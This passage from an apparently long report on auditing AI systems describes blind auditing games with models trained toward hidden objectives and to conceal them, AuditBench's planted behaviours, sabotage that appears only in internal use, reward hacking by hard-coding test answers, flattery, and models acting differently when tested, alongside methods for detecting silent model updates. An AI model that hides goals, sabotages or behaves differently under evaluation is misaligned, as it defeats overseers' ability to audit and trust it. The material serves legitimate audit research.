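| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 | Found them through black-box attacks, then a search of the data |
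| 4 | Queries only | Over 14 | Over 70 | Did not find the objective |

Teams 1 and 2 used sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's activations into many separate features. Each feature tends to respond to a recognisable topic, which people work out by reading the training texts that activate it most. The researcher in team 1 entered a sentence describing the assistant as an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then examined almost 200 of the most active features before finding one that led to the invented documents. Most of the researcher's teammates were still asleep, so the organisers split the original team in two to let the others continue. The 1.5 hours is therefore the time of the fastest person in a larger group, and a typical auditor with the same access might need much longer.

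Team 2 first chatted with the model and listed its odd habits, such as adding a film recommendation to an unrelated answer. The team found a feature that was active at these abrupt changes of subject, then looked at similar features. These led to a hidden-scratchpad label that the organisers had accidentally left in 44 of the 70,000 demonstrations. The team used the label to extract more odd behaviours, put them into one prompt, and found the invented documents through the eighth most active feature.

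Team 3 wasn't allowed to use sparse autoencoders, and in practice it used the model only as a black box. Its main technique was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues it. The team started the answer with an unfinished private note about what to leave out, and sampled hundreds of continuations. Some mentioned reward models and the Oxford study. Before the team could search the training data for these terms, its search for a fictional person's name turned up one of the documents. The name recurred only because the model that wrote the documents reused a small set of names. Marks and colleagues don't think this coincidence changed the outcome, since the planned searches would have found the documents immediately.

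Team 4, whose members came from outside Anthropic, identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found their cause. It came close when it asked the model to rate its own sycophancy, or tendency to please, from 1 to 10, and the average answer was 8.5. The organisers are confident that queries alone could have been enough, because a direct question about the Oxford study produced all 52 errors, but the team had no reason to ask about such a study. It also couldn't rule out that the developer had trained each odd habit separately. Looking at the data would have ruled that out.

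The comparison between teams 3 and 4 suggests that access to the training data, rather than to the model's internals, made the difference. Both teams used the model only through queries, but team 3 also had the training data. The experiment is therefore better evidence for outside-the-box access than for white-box access. A follow-up test by Marks and colleagues supports this reading. They gave team 1's sentence to a small text-search model, without using the model under audit, and an invented document was the 20th closest match. Sparse autoencoders did better when the search started from an example of odd behaviour, such as a recipe with unwanted chocolate. Even so, the researchers wanted more blinded experiments before judging how useful such tools are in practice.

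Four teams is also a very small sample, and the teams differed in size and background. If one team was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team that could only query the model. The steps the teams took are more informative than the count of three successes and one failure, because they show which evidence led to the answer.

### Automated auditors

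Human teams are hard to assemble, and nobody can play the same game twice once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of the experiment with its data in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so that others could test their methods on a similar model. Bricken and colleagues had meanwhile replaced the human teams with AI agents, in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps of an investigation. Two other tools from 2025 automate parts of the work. Petri expands short instructions into long conversations that probe a model's behaviour, and Bloom generates whole behavioural tests from such instructions.

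In the largest comparison so far, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. These included withholding information when users might harm animals, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations on AI safety. The researchers trained four models for each behaviour, making 56 in total. Of each four, two learned from documents that described the behaviour and two from conversations that demonstrated it. Within each pair, one model received lighter training against revealing the behaviour, based only on good examples, and the other received stronger training that also penalised revealing answers.

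The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, another Anthropic model. It could chat with the target model and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (fragments of text), it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 tool set-ups, for a total of more than 11,000 audits.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
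|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues plain text outside the usual chat format. In a second technique, it writes the user's next message. Both can reveal information that the model was trained to leave out of its own answers. The three best tools are all black-box, and they helped only when another language model wrote a wide range of prompts for them.

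White-box tools helped most on models trained on documents with the lighter secrecy training, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from demonstrations with the same secrecy training. After the stronger secrecy training, they lowered the rate by three to four percentage points for both kinds of model. Text completion with a helper found 86.6% of the behaviours in the easiest group. In the hardest group, which combined demonstrations with stronger secrecy training, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points. This may be partly because Sheshadri and colleagues had refined their tools on 12 models that all had the lighter secrecy training.

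These results may not contradict Casper and colleagues, because the white-box tools often produced useful evidence that the agent then failed to use. On a model that cheated in programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code, a sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent went on asking general questions about puzzles. The agent also made poor use of black-box tools. In two thirds of the audits that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never used it. When given the Petri summaries, it questioned the target model about a third as often as it did without them, and much of that questioning pursued suspicions taken from the summaries. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads. A more capable agent, or a person, might get more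 from the same tools.

The experiment also doesn't show that ordinary access to a product is nearly as good as access to the weights. Prefilling an answer and switching off the chat format count as black-box tools because they don't use the model's internals, but a reviewer who sends letters through the hospital's software can't use either unless the developer provides a special connection.

Repeating an audit helps less than the average success rate suggests, because the chance of success depends heavily on the behaviour. If every audit had an independent 35.5% chance of success, five audits would find the behaviour at least once 89% of the time. Using chat alone, the agent recognised the concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but in one of the models trained to criticise proposed AI regulation, it found the bias in only 1 of 16. At that rate, five audits would find the bias 28%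 of the time, and the auditor would still have to pick the right guess out of 50. For the same model, the agent found the bias in 8 of 16 audits with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with a tool that describes activations in ordinary language, and 15 using prefilling with a helper. For a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, none of the white-box tools helped, but generating the user's messages did, because many of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic.

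### From planted faults to real ones

If an audit method misses a planted fault, that is clear evidence that it can miss faults of that kind. If it finds the fault, the result is harder to interpret, because the fault may have been unusually easy or hard to find.

Planted faults can be easier to find than real ones. In Marks and colleagues' experiment, the documents that caused the fault stated it openly, so a team could identify it by finding the right text. Real objectives may come from many scattered influences in the training data that never mention them. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the kind of narrow training they used changes a small and readable part of a model's internals, which may make the fault easier to detect than one that developed gradually. However, training a model to hide a planted fault makes it harder to find. The developer of a hospital's referral model is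 unlikely to have trained it to hide that it marks down letters from one clinic, so a simple comparison between clinics might reveal the fault.

In both experiments, the auditors also knew there was something to find. A real reviewer has to decide when to stop looking, and may have to report that a system seems sound. *AuditBench* doesn't measure how well an agent would do this, because it doesn't penalize nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. Suppose the board again starts with a 20% chance of a serious fault, and a sound system always passes. If the audit finds such faults 58% of the time, a pass lowers the chance to 0.084/0.884, or about 10%. If it finds them 22% of the time, as the average tool did in the hardest group of models, a pass lowers the chance only to 16%. Nobody knows which detection rate is more accurate for faults that arise by themselves.

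In another blind auditing game in 2026, Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or making unwanted changes to code, but this time did not train them to hide it. The models generally committed sabotage only when the company used them internally, so an outsider who tested one only as a customer would probably see nothing wrong. The hospital has a similar reason to insist on tests with its own prompt and guidelines. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which would make good behaviour during a review weaker evidence about ordinary use.

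All these experiments put the fault in the model's weights, not in a scanner, a routing rule or the habits of the evening shift. They don't measure how much reviewers gain from reading incident reports or interviewing clerks, although these may be the best ways to find many of the faults in a deployed system. An experiment that measured this would be fairly easy to design. A hospital could alter a copy of its system in known ways, such as removing a page of the guidelines, and give one group of reviewers the change log and another only the test connection.

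### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits of the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. The levels describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
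| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of logs; part of the training data; staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
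| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; all training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

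At level 1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That is useful, but auditors learn little about the rest of the company. At level 2, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, but still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Level 4 is meant for cases like an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat if it could.

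The planted-fault experiments give some support to this order, in which auditors see part of the training data before they get full access to the weights. What auditors find depends heavily on how that part is chosen. In Marks and colleagues' experiment, a random 1% of the 4.5 million sequences would have contained four or five from the invented documents on average, and would have missed them all only about 1% of the time. If the developer had chosen the sample, it could have left them all out. An auditor at level 2 should therefore draw the sample, or at least watch someone draw it.

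Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as loose and very uncertain. Even the lowest is more than most hospitals could pay to audit a single product. If 400 hospitals use the same model, they could split the cost of a $1 million audit of the developer and pay $2,500 each, but each would still have to check its own part of the system. For developers of the most capable systems, Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

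The paper also estimated in January 2026 when each level would become feasible. Level 1 was already feasible, and Fortune (2026) likened it to the external evaluations AI companies were then using. The estimate for level 2 was early to mid-2026, if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising their methods. The estimates were early 2027 for level 3 and late 2027 for level 4, both marked as uncertain.

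The date for level 2 has passed, but it remains unclear whether the forecast held. The forecast was about when such audits would become possible, not whether anyone would carry one out. AVERI, the institute behind the proposal, did not plan to become a regular auditor. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage described plans for pilot audits to get the practice started, which leaves most of the work to other organisations. A company's announcement that outsiders have tested its model would not confirm the forecast, because the testing may have been only a few weeks of queries, which is level 1. To confirm it, an auditor would have to spend months on a company, repeat a sample of its internal tests, see logs and training data, interview staff in several departments, and verify that the audited model was the one in use.

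## Measuring unannounced changes in hosted language models

Even a thorough audit describes only one version of a model, and most operators don't control which version they use. The hospital's letters go to a hosted model, which runs on computers belonging to the developer or a hosting company. Either company can alter the model without changing its name, address or price. Researchers have therefore tried to detect such changes from outside by comparing a model's answers on different dates.

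### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

The best-known comparison, now mainly of historical interest, is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). It compared how the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the same questions. Some results improved and others fell sharply.

| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
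|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Code that ran exactly as delivered | 52.0% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Questions that require combining several facts | 1.2% | 37.8% | 22.8% | 14.0% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.1% | 54.3% | 54.7% |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |

The paper's test on prime numbers caused a public dispute. The first version of the paper tested only primes, and GPT-4 recognised 97.6% of them in March and 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. The essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that a model could score 100% on this test by calling every number prime. It described a further test on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, in which the March model called nearly all of them prime and the June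 model called nearly all of them composite. On this reading, neither model could tell whether a number was prime, and only the default guess had changed.

Chen and colleagues then added 500 randomly chosen composites, which produced the figures in the table. In March, GPT-4 recognised 98% of the primes and 70% of the composites, so it was not just guessing. But the composites used in the essay had no factor below 30, while about 19 in 20 composites in the tested range do. The March version could apparently recognise many easy composites, such as numbers ending in 5, while failing on the hard ones.

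Much of the decline came from a change in how GPT-4 followed instructions. In June it mostly ignored Chen and colleagues' instruction to think step by step, so its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without the instruction, the March version scored only 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. This supports the essay's distinction between capability, which a model acquires in its long initial training, and behaviour, which developers can easily alter through fine-tuning. The results show that GPT-4's behaviour changed greatly, but not that it had lost an ability.

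Either can harm an operator. The June version of GPT-4 tended to add explanatory text to its code, which made the code fail when a program ran it directly. If the referral model started to answer "Urgent, because of the chest pain" instead of "urgent", the hospital's output filter would send every such letter to a nurse, even though the model's judgement was as good as before. OpenAI acknowledged in July 2023 that some tasks might get worse while most measures improved. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was declining, but thought the lack of release notes might be the more important issue.

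The study also compared two versions that OpenAI openly offered as different, so it doesn't measure how often a model changes under the same name. Measuring that requires querying the same name repeatedly over time. One attempt, DailyBench, ran a general test on five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Tracking log probabilities

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a far cheaper method. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. Comparing these numbers over time can reveal a change in the model that doesn't show up in the text. For example, a model might answer "Hello" on two dates even though the probability of "Hello"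 fell from 60% to 55% between them.

The numbers also vary a little between identical requests to an unchanged model. Servers process requests in batches, so other customers' requests affect the arithmetic, and successive requests may go to different processors. A single difference therefore proves nothing, and the method compares averages:

1. Send a fixed prompt, the single letter "x", and ask for one token of output.
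2. Repeat this *N* times and record the log probability of each token the provider lists. If a token is missing from one reply, use the lowest value in that reply.
3. Average the values for each token.
4. Do the same on a later date.
5. Take the difference between the two averages for each token, ignore its sign, and average these differences over all *n* tokens.

If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the two averages for token *i*, the result is

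*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|.

Suppose a provider lists two tokens, "Hello" and "It", and someone collects four replies on each date.

| Reply | "Hello", 1 March | "It", 1 March | "Hello", 1 April | "It", 1 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.60 | −1.08 |
| 2 | −0.52 | −1.21 | −0.58 | −1.09 |
| 3 | −0.51 | −1.19 | −0.59 | −1.07 |
| 4 | −0.51 | −1.20 | −0.59 | −1.08 |
| Average | −0.51 | −1.20 | −0.59 | −1.08 |

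The averages differ by 0.08 for "Hello" and 0.12 for "It", so *S* = (0.08 + 0.12)/2 = 0.10. The tester uses a permutation test to judge whether this is more than chance variation. If the model hasn't changed, the date of a reply makes no difference, so the tester can shuffle all eight replies and divide them into two groups of four. There are 70 ways to do this. Only the real grouping and the same grouping with the dates swapped give an *S* as large as 0.10, because any other grouping mixes March and April replies and brings the averages closer together. The *p*-value is the share of groupings with an *S* at least as large as the real one, which here is 2/70, or about 3%. At the usual 5% threshold, the tester would conclude that something had changed. With more replies there are too many groupings to list, so the tester uses a random sample of them.

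Prompting a model with the single character "x" can reveal a change in how it handles medical letters. Fine-tuning usually shifts most of a model's weights slightly, as does quantization, in which a provider stores the weights less precisely to save money. These shifts alter the model's output probabilities for almost any prompt, including a meaningless one.

To test this, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered copies of each of five small open models. They fine-tuned some copies, removed weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that the method gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

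| Method | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The confidence intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra test overlap, so it is uncertain which is more accurate, but log-probability tracking costs far less at GPT-4.1's prices. For $0.14, a tester gets one single-token reply an hour. At that rate, collecting the ten replies that the experiment used for each side of a comparison would take ten hours after a change. Log-probability tracking reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, whereas the algebra test needed about 6% and model equality testing needed half.

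### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (each one model at one provider's address) every hour for more than four months in 2025. They flagged a change only if *S* exceeded 1.0, ten times the value in the example above, and rose at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level at that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year | Endpoints | Endpoint-years of monitoring |
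|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All | 37 | 0.86 | 189 | 42.8 |

These rates can replace the invented ones in exp(−*rt*), the formula for the chance of no change. At Nebius's rate of 0.9 a year, an endpoint has a 41% chance of going one year without a suspected change and a 3% chance of going four years. The estimate is rough because it rests on only seven changes, three of which occurred on a single endpoint within about three months.

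A provider with a zero in the table may still change its models. By the rule of three, seeing no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years is compatible with a rate of up to 3/6.9, or 0.43 changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint would have only an 18% chance of going four years without a change. The limit may be higher, because one provider's endpoints probably tend to change together. The study also missed small changes across all endpoints because its thresholds were high.

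Nobody has confirmed what the 37 changes were. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about the earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models. The copy of such a model on a provider's servers can change, even though customers might expect these models to be the most stable because anyone can download a fixed copy.

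A detected change may be harmless. At one Chutes endpoint, the names of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software labels them. A provider might also have moved a model to new hardware or corrected an earlier mistake. Other changes are more serious. In 2025, the version of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X ran with an altered system prompt on three occasions, which the company blamed on rogue employees in two cases and a bad update in the third. Log-probability tracking doesn't show which kind of change occurred. The hospital should rerun its test letters after an alarm, because only those letters can show whether the grading has got worse.

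### Methods that use only the text

Most providers don't return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned them. Providers can also restrict the requests that tracking depends on. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, but not on its own service.

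*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces an alternative, B3IT, that needs only the model's answers. It uses the temperature setting, which controls how much randomness a model adds when it picks a token. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so it usually gives the same answer every time. But for some prompts, called border inputs, two tokens are so nearly tied that rounding and small fluctuations on the server decide between them, and the answer varies. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, which makes border inputs sensitive detectors of such changes.

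B3IT finds border inputs by sending many short random prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. It then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a baseline. Each later check needs only three answers per prompt. If two answers to a prompt are equally likely, an unchanged model has a one in four chance, or 2 × (1/2)³, of giving the same answer all three times. If the prompts behave independently, this will happen on all five in about one of every 1,000 checks.

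In laboratory tests on nine open models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The best competing text-only method reached 0.61 at about that price and 0.88 at $67 a year. The researchers found at least one border input on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how thoroughly they searched.

Chauvin and colleagues also checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the 2025 study. The two studies used different endpoints and thresholds, and 23 days is a short period, so this isn't good evidence that changes have become more common. One of these changes matched an entry in the public changelog of the hosting company Together AI. On 29 January, the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to a newer model with twice as many weights, which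 customers could have learned from the changelog but not from the model name in their software.

Border inputs have to be found separately for each endpoint, and again after a change. The Stability Monitor, which Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe, avoids this by using the same prompts everywhere. It sends 800 short requests and converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers lie close together. The resulting collection is the endpoint's fingerprint. To compare a stored fingerprint *X* with a new one *Y*, the monitor computes an energy distance for each prompt and adds up the results:

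2 × (average distance between an answer in *X* and one in *Y*) − (average distance within *X*) − (average distance within *Y*).

If both sets of answers come from the same distribution, the result is close to zero, however varied the answers are. A permutation test then gives a *p*-value, as before. An hourly test at the 5% threshold would raise about one false alarm a day, so the monitor accumulates evidence over successive fingerprints and raises an alarm only when the total passes a set limit.

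Leshin and colleagues, most of whom work for the company that runs the monitor, tested it on five kinds of deliberate change. The monitor detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and quantization at the next hourly fingerprint. It took 18 fingerprints to detect a small change in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6.

In November 2025, the monitor found no changes in the model Kimi K2 when its developer, Moonshot, served it. At another provider, DeepInfra, nearly every fingerprint of the same model raised an alarm. Such constant variation makes it hard to tell when one version ends and the next begins. In December, the monitor flagged a change at a third provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched to another hardware supplier as part of routine maintenance after a machine failed.

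Model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced, compares longer answers from two endpoints. The tester usually sends 25 prompts to each endpoint, collects 50-token answers, and counts the positions where the texts differ. If answers from different endpoints differ more than answers from the same one, the endpoints probably serve different models. The method scored low in the 2025 benchmark partly because many of the alterations were small, and it may do better when a provider swaps one model for another.

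The same idea can reveal whether a reseller supplies the model it advertises. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) give both the reseller and a trusted source simple prompts, such as to pick a letter, number or colour. Models differ in which answers they give most often, so the pattern of answers helps to identify them. An audit with five such prompts takes 250 requests to the reseller and costs between $0.003 and $0.048. The method had high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models. It also produced false accusations, because a different system prompt or setting could change the pattern even when the reseller supplied the right model. The hospital could use this test to show that its supplier's model matches the developer's current one, but both could have changed since the last audit.

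All these methods work best when the provider isn't trying to defeat them. A provider could recognise an hourly request consisting of "x" and send it to an old copy of the model while everyone else gets the new one. Chauvin and colleagues reply that this could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being discovered would damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Their argument is reasonable for everyday monitoring, where most changes are probably routine, but much weaker if a provider has a strong reason to conceal a change from a regulator.

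### Which system an evaluation describes

These methods help establish whether the system in use is still the one that was evaluated. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) argue in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that this must be established before anyone can rely on an old evaluation. A security warning for ordinary software lists the affected versions, so users can check whether their copy is one of them. The name of a hosted model does not allow this check, because it refers to whatever combination of weights, prompts, filters and hardware the provider is running at that moment.

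They state the requirement formally. Let *r*(*i*; *c*) be the configuration that someone reaches by using the name *i* in circumstances *c*, such as a particular date or country. The name is stable over a set of circumstances *C* if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same for every *c* in *C*. A claim about a system is bound if the system's name is stable over all the circumstances in which people want to use the claim, and unbound otherwise. An unbound claim may be true of the system that the evaluator tested, but nobody can tell from the name whether it applies to the current one.

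In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o noticeably more flattering, and the company reversed it within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout. Researchers who had evaluated GPT-4o shortly before couldn't tell whether their results still applied.

Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether OpenAI's own labels are enough to detect unannounced changes. Some of the company's interfaces return a code called the system fingerprint, which identifies the configuration that handled a request. Between March and May 2026, the researchers collected 69,600 of these codes from six model names, always using the same prompt, settings and account. Four of the names were dated snapshots, which customers generally treat as fixed. Even the most stable snapshot returned 37 different codes, and its most common code accounted for only 18.8% of requests. Requests to the undated name gpt-4.1 returned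 223 different codes.

This shows that the code can't serve as a version number, but it doesn't show that the models behaved differently. OpenAI hasn't publicly explained exactly what the code covers, and a new code could reflect only a different group of processors. The snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 returned 129 codes in spring 2026, although log-probability tracking had found no large change in it between June and December 2025. The periods differ, but the results suggest that configurations may change far more often than behaviour does.

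If a claim about a hosted model stopped applying whenever the configuration changed, hardly any evaluation would remain valid for a day. Ristea and Mavroudis avoid this by counting only materially different configurations, but how to decide what is material is still unsolved. For the hospital, a sensible test is whether the change could alter the share of urgent letters that the system catches. The hospital can find this out by rerunning stored letters, but not from the supplier's name for the model.

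### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Operators would need fewer tests if providers published what they changed and which version they had evaluated. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined how far nine developers that sell access to their own models do this. Its Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions, worth up to 37 points in total, about version names, changelogs, retirement of old models, safety evaluations and support for outside monitoring. It uses only public documents and ordinary customer access. The average score was 16.4. OpenAI scored highest (23), followed by Cohere (22) and Anthropic (20), and Meta scored lowest (8).

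The individual answers are more useful than the totals.

| What the developer provides | Developers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 |
| A documented way to request one fixed version | 5 |
| A list showing which version each general name currently refers to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1 |
| A way for outsiders to connect the served model to its evaluation | 0 |

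Most of these developers publish substantial safety results, but the last row contains a zero because a reader can't connect those results to the model that answers a customer's request. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives detailed safety scores for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking", but customers request dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report doesn't say which of these produced the scores. Anthropic comes closest because it names the released version it tested, but outsiders have to trust that it serves that same version.

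General names are even less stable. Over 19 months, DeepSeek used the name deepseek-chat for ten successive documented releases. DeepSeek published these updates, so they weren't silent, but software that used the name would have moved from one model to the next automatically.

The same model can also differ between suppliers. Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, and OpenAI's own service doesn't. Together AI states the numerical precision at which it stores the weights of an open OpenAI model, while Groq serves the same model without stating the precision. An evaluation done through one supplier may therefore not apply to a hospital that buys from another.

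One person did all the scoring for the scorecard, and nobody has measured whether a second scorer would reach the same totals. A co-author checked whether the evidence justified each score and whether similar evidence had received similar treatment. That makes large errors less likely, but a difference of one or two points between developers means little. The finding of zero is firmer, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples. The scores measure only public disclosure, so a low one doesn't show that a developer changes its models often or handles changes badly. Meta's service was partly closed to new customers during the study, which limited what Abraham and Bucknall could check.

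Some of the missing information would be easy to supply. The hosting company Replicate identifies each model version by a content hash, a code computed from the version's files that changes if the files do, and lets customers keep requesting old versions. An evaluator can therefore record exactly which version produced a result, and a later reviewer can request it again. Both still have to trust Replicate to run the version it names, and only cryptographic or hardware proof could remove the need for that trust.

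Abraham and Bucknall also suggest rules for when providers should report a change. A large shift in abilities or refusals would require a new evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documents, and a change to a prompt, filter, routing rule or other component would require a public notice within a fixed time. This is more practical than a single definition of "material" because a small edit would need only a notice. However, the thresholds are only illustrations, and providers could learn to keep the standard test scores steady while behaviour changed elsewhere.

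### What an operator has to save in advance

Every method for detecting change compares the present model with a record from the past. If the hospital saved no such record four years ago, it can measure how well the system grades letters today, but it can't reconstruct when the model changed. It also can't determine how the earlier version would have graded the same letters unless the developer still offers the old snapshot.

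The hospital may have kept part of a baseline without meaning to. If patient records still contain the original letters and the grades they received, staff can send the letters through the system again. Some grades will differ by chance, so staff should send each letter several times. A clear shift would show that something in the system had changed since the original grading. Without the old prompt, guidelines and settings, staff couldn't tell whether the developer's model or the hospital's own changes had caused the shift.

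Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose a more deliberate approach for operators. The operator first writes down what the model must do, with a threshold for each requirement. It then groups test cases by risk, runs each case several times, and stores the results with the date, prompt and model name. Before adopting an update, it compares every group's results with its threshold. For the hospital, one requirement might be that the system catches 95% of urgent letters, and another that every answer is exactly "urgent" or "routine". Chest pain, children's referrals and handwritten letters could each form a group, so that an improvement in one doesn't hide a decline in another.

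The stored results should include the grade for each letter as well as the overall score. Two versions might each miss 80 of 1,600 urgent letters, and so both score 95%, but share only 20 of those misses. The new version would then miss 60 letters that the old one caught. If those 60 letters all came from patients with the same condition, the hospital would want to know.

Chishti and colleagues tried their approach on seven Claude models with 25 programming prompts. They ran each prompt three to five times and checked the answers largely by hand. In one case, a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suggest an unannounced infrastructure change as the cause, but with so few runs, ordinary variation could explain the difference equally well. The trial shows that an operator can carry out such tests, but it provides little evidence of how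 many real problems they would catch.

An operator also can't refuse an update it doesn't know about. In August and September 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded some of Claude's answers, and one of them, at its worst, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Chauvin and colleagues note that the faults went undetected for weeks. In a case like this, Chishti and colleagues' checks could only limit the damage after the change had reached customers. The hospital would need frequent tests and a fallback, such as having nurses grade the letters until the system met its thresholds again.

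B3IT monitors the developer's endpoint for a few dollars a year and could detect a slight change in the model overnight, but it would miss a fault in the hospital's scanner because its prompts never pass through the scanner. Regular tests with stored letters cover every layer of the system, but a small set may miss a subtle change in the model. The hospital should save a baseline for both, starting with the version the reviewer has just examined, because the 93% result applies to that version.

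## Follow-up studies of predictive models in long service

Rerunning stored letters can show that a model has changed, but not whether an unchanged model still suits today's patients. To find that out, a reviewer has to compare the model's answers with what happened later. Hospitals are a good place to look because they record outcomes and have used predictive models for decades. These models take facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, and estimate a risk, for example a 20% chance of infection. Years later, a reviewer can count how many patients given that estimate became infected.

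### Changed inputs and changed meanings

*Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (Al-Horani and Tadesse, 2026) gives a clinical example of both kinds of drift, in a model's inputs and in what those inputs mean. If a laboratory buys new instruments that give slightly higher readings, the model receives higher numbers for patients who are no sicker than before. If doctors adopt a new treatment guideline, the readings stay the same, but patients with those readings may recover more often.

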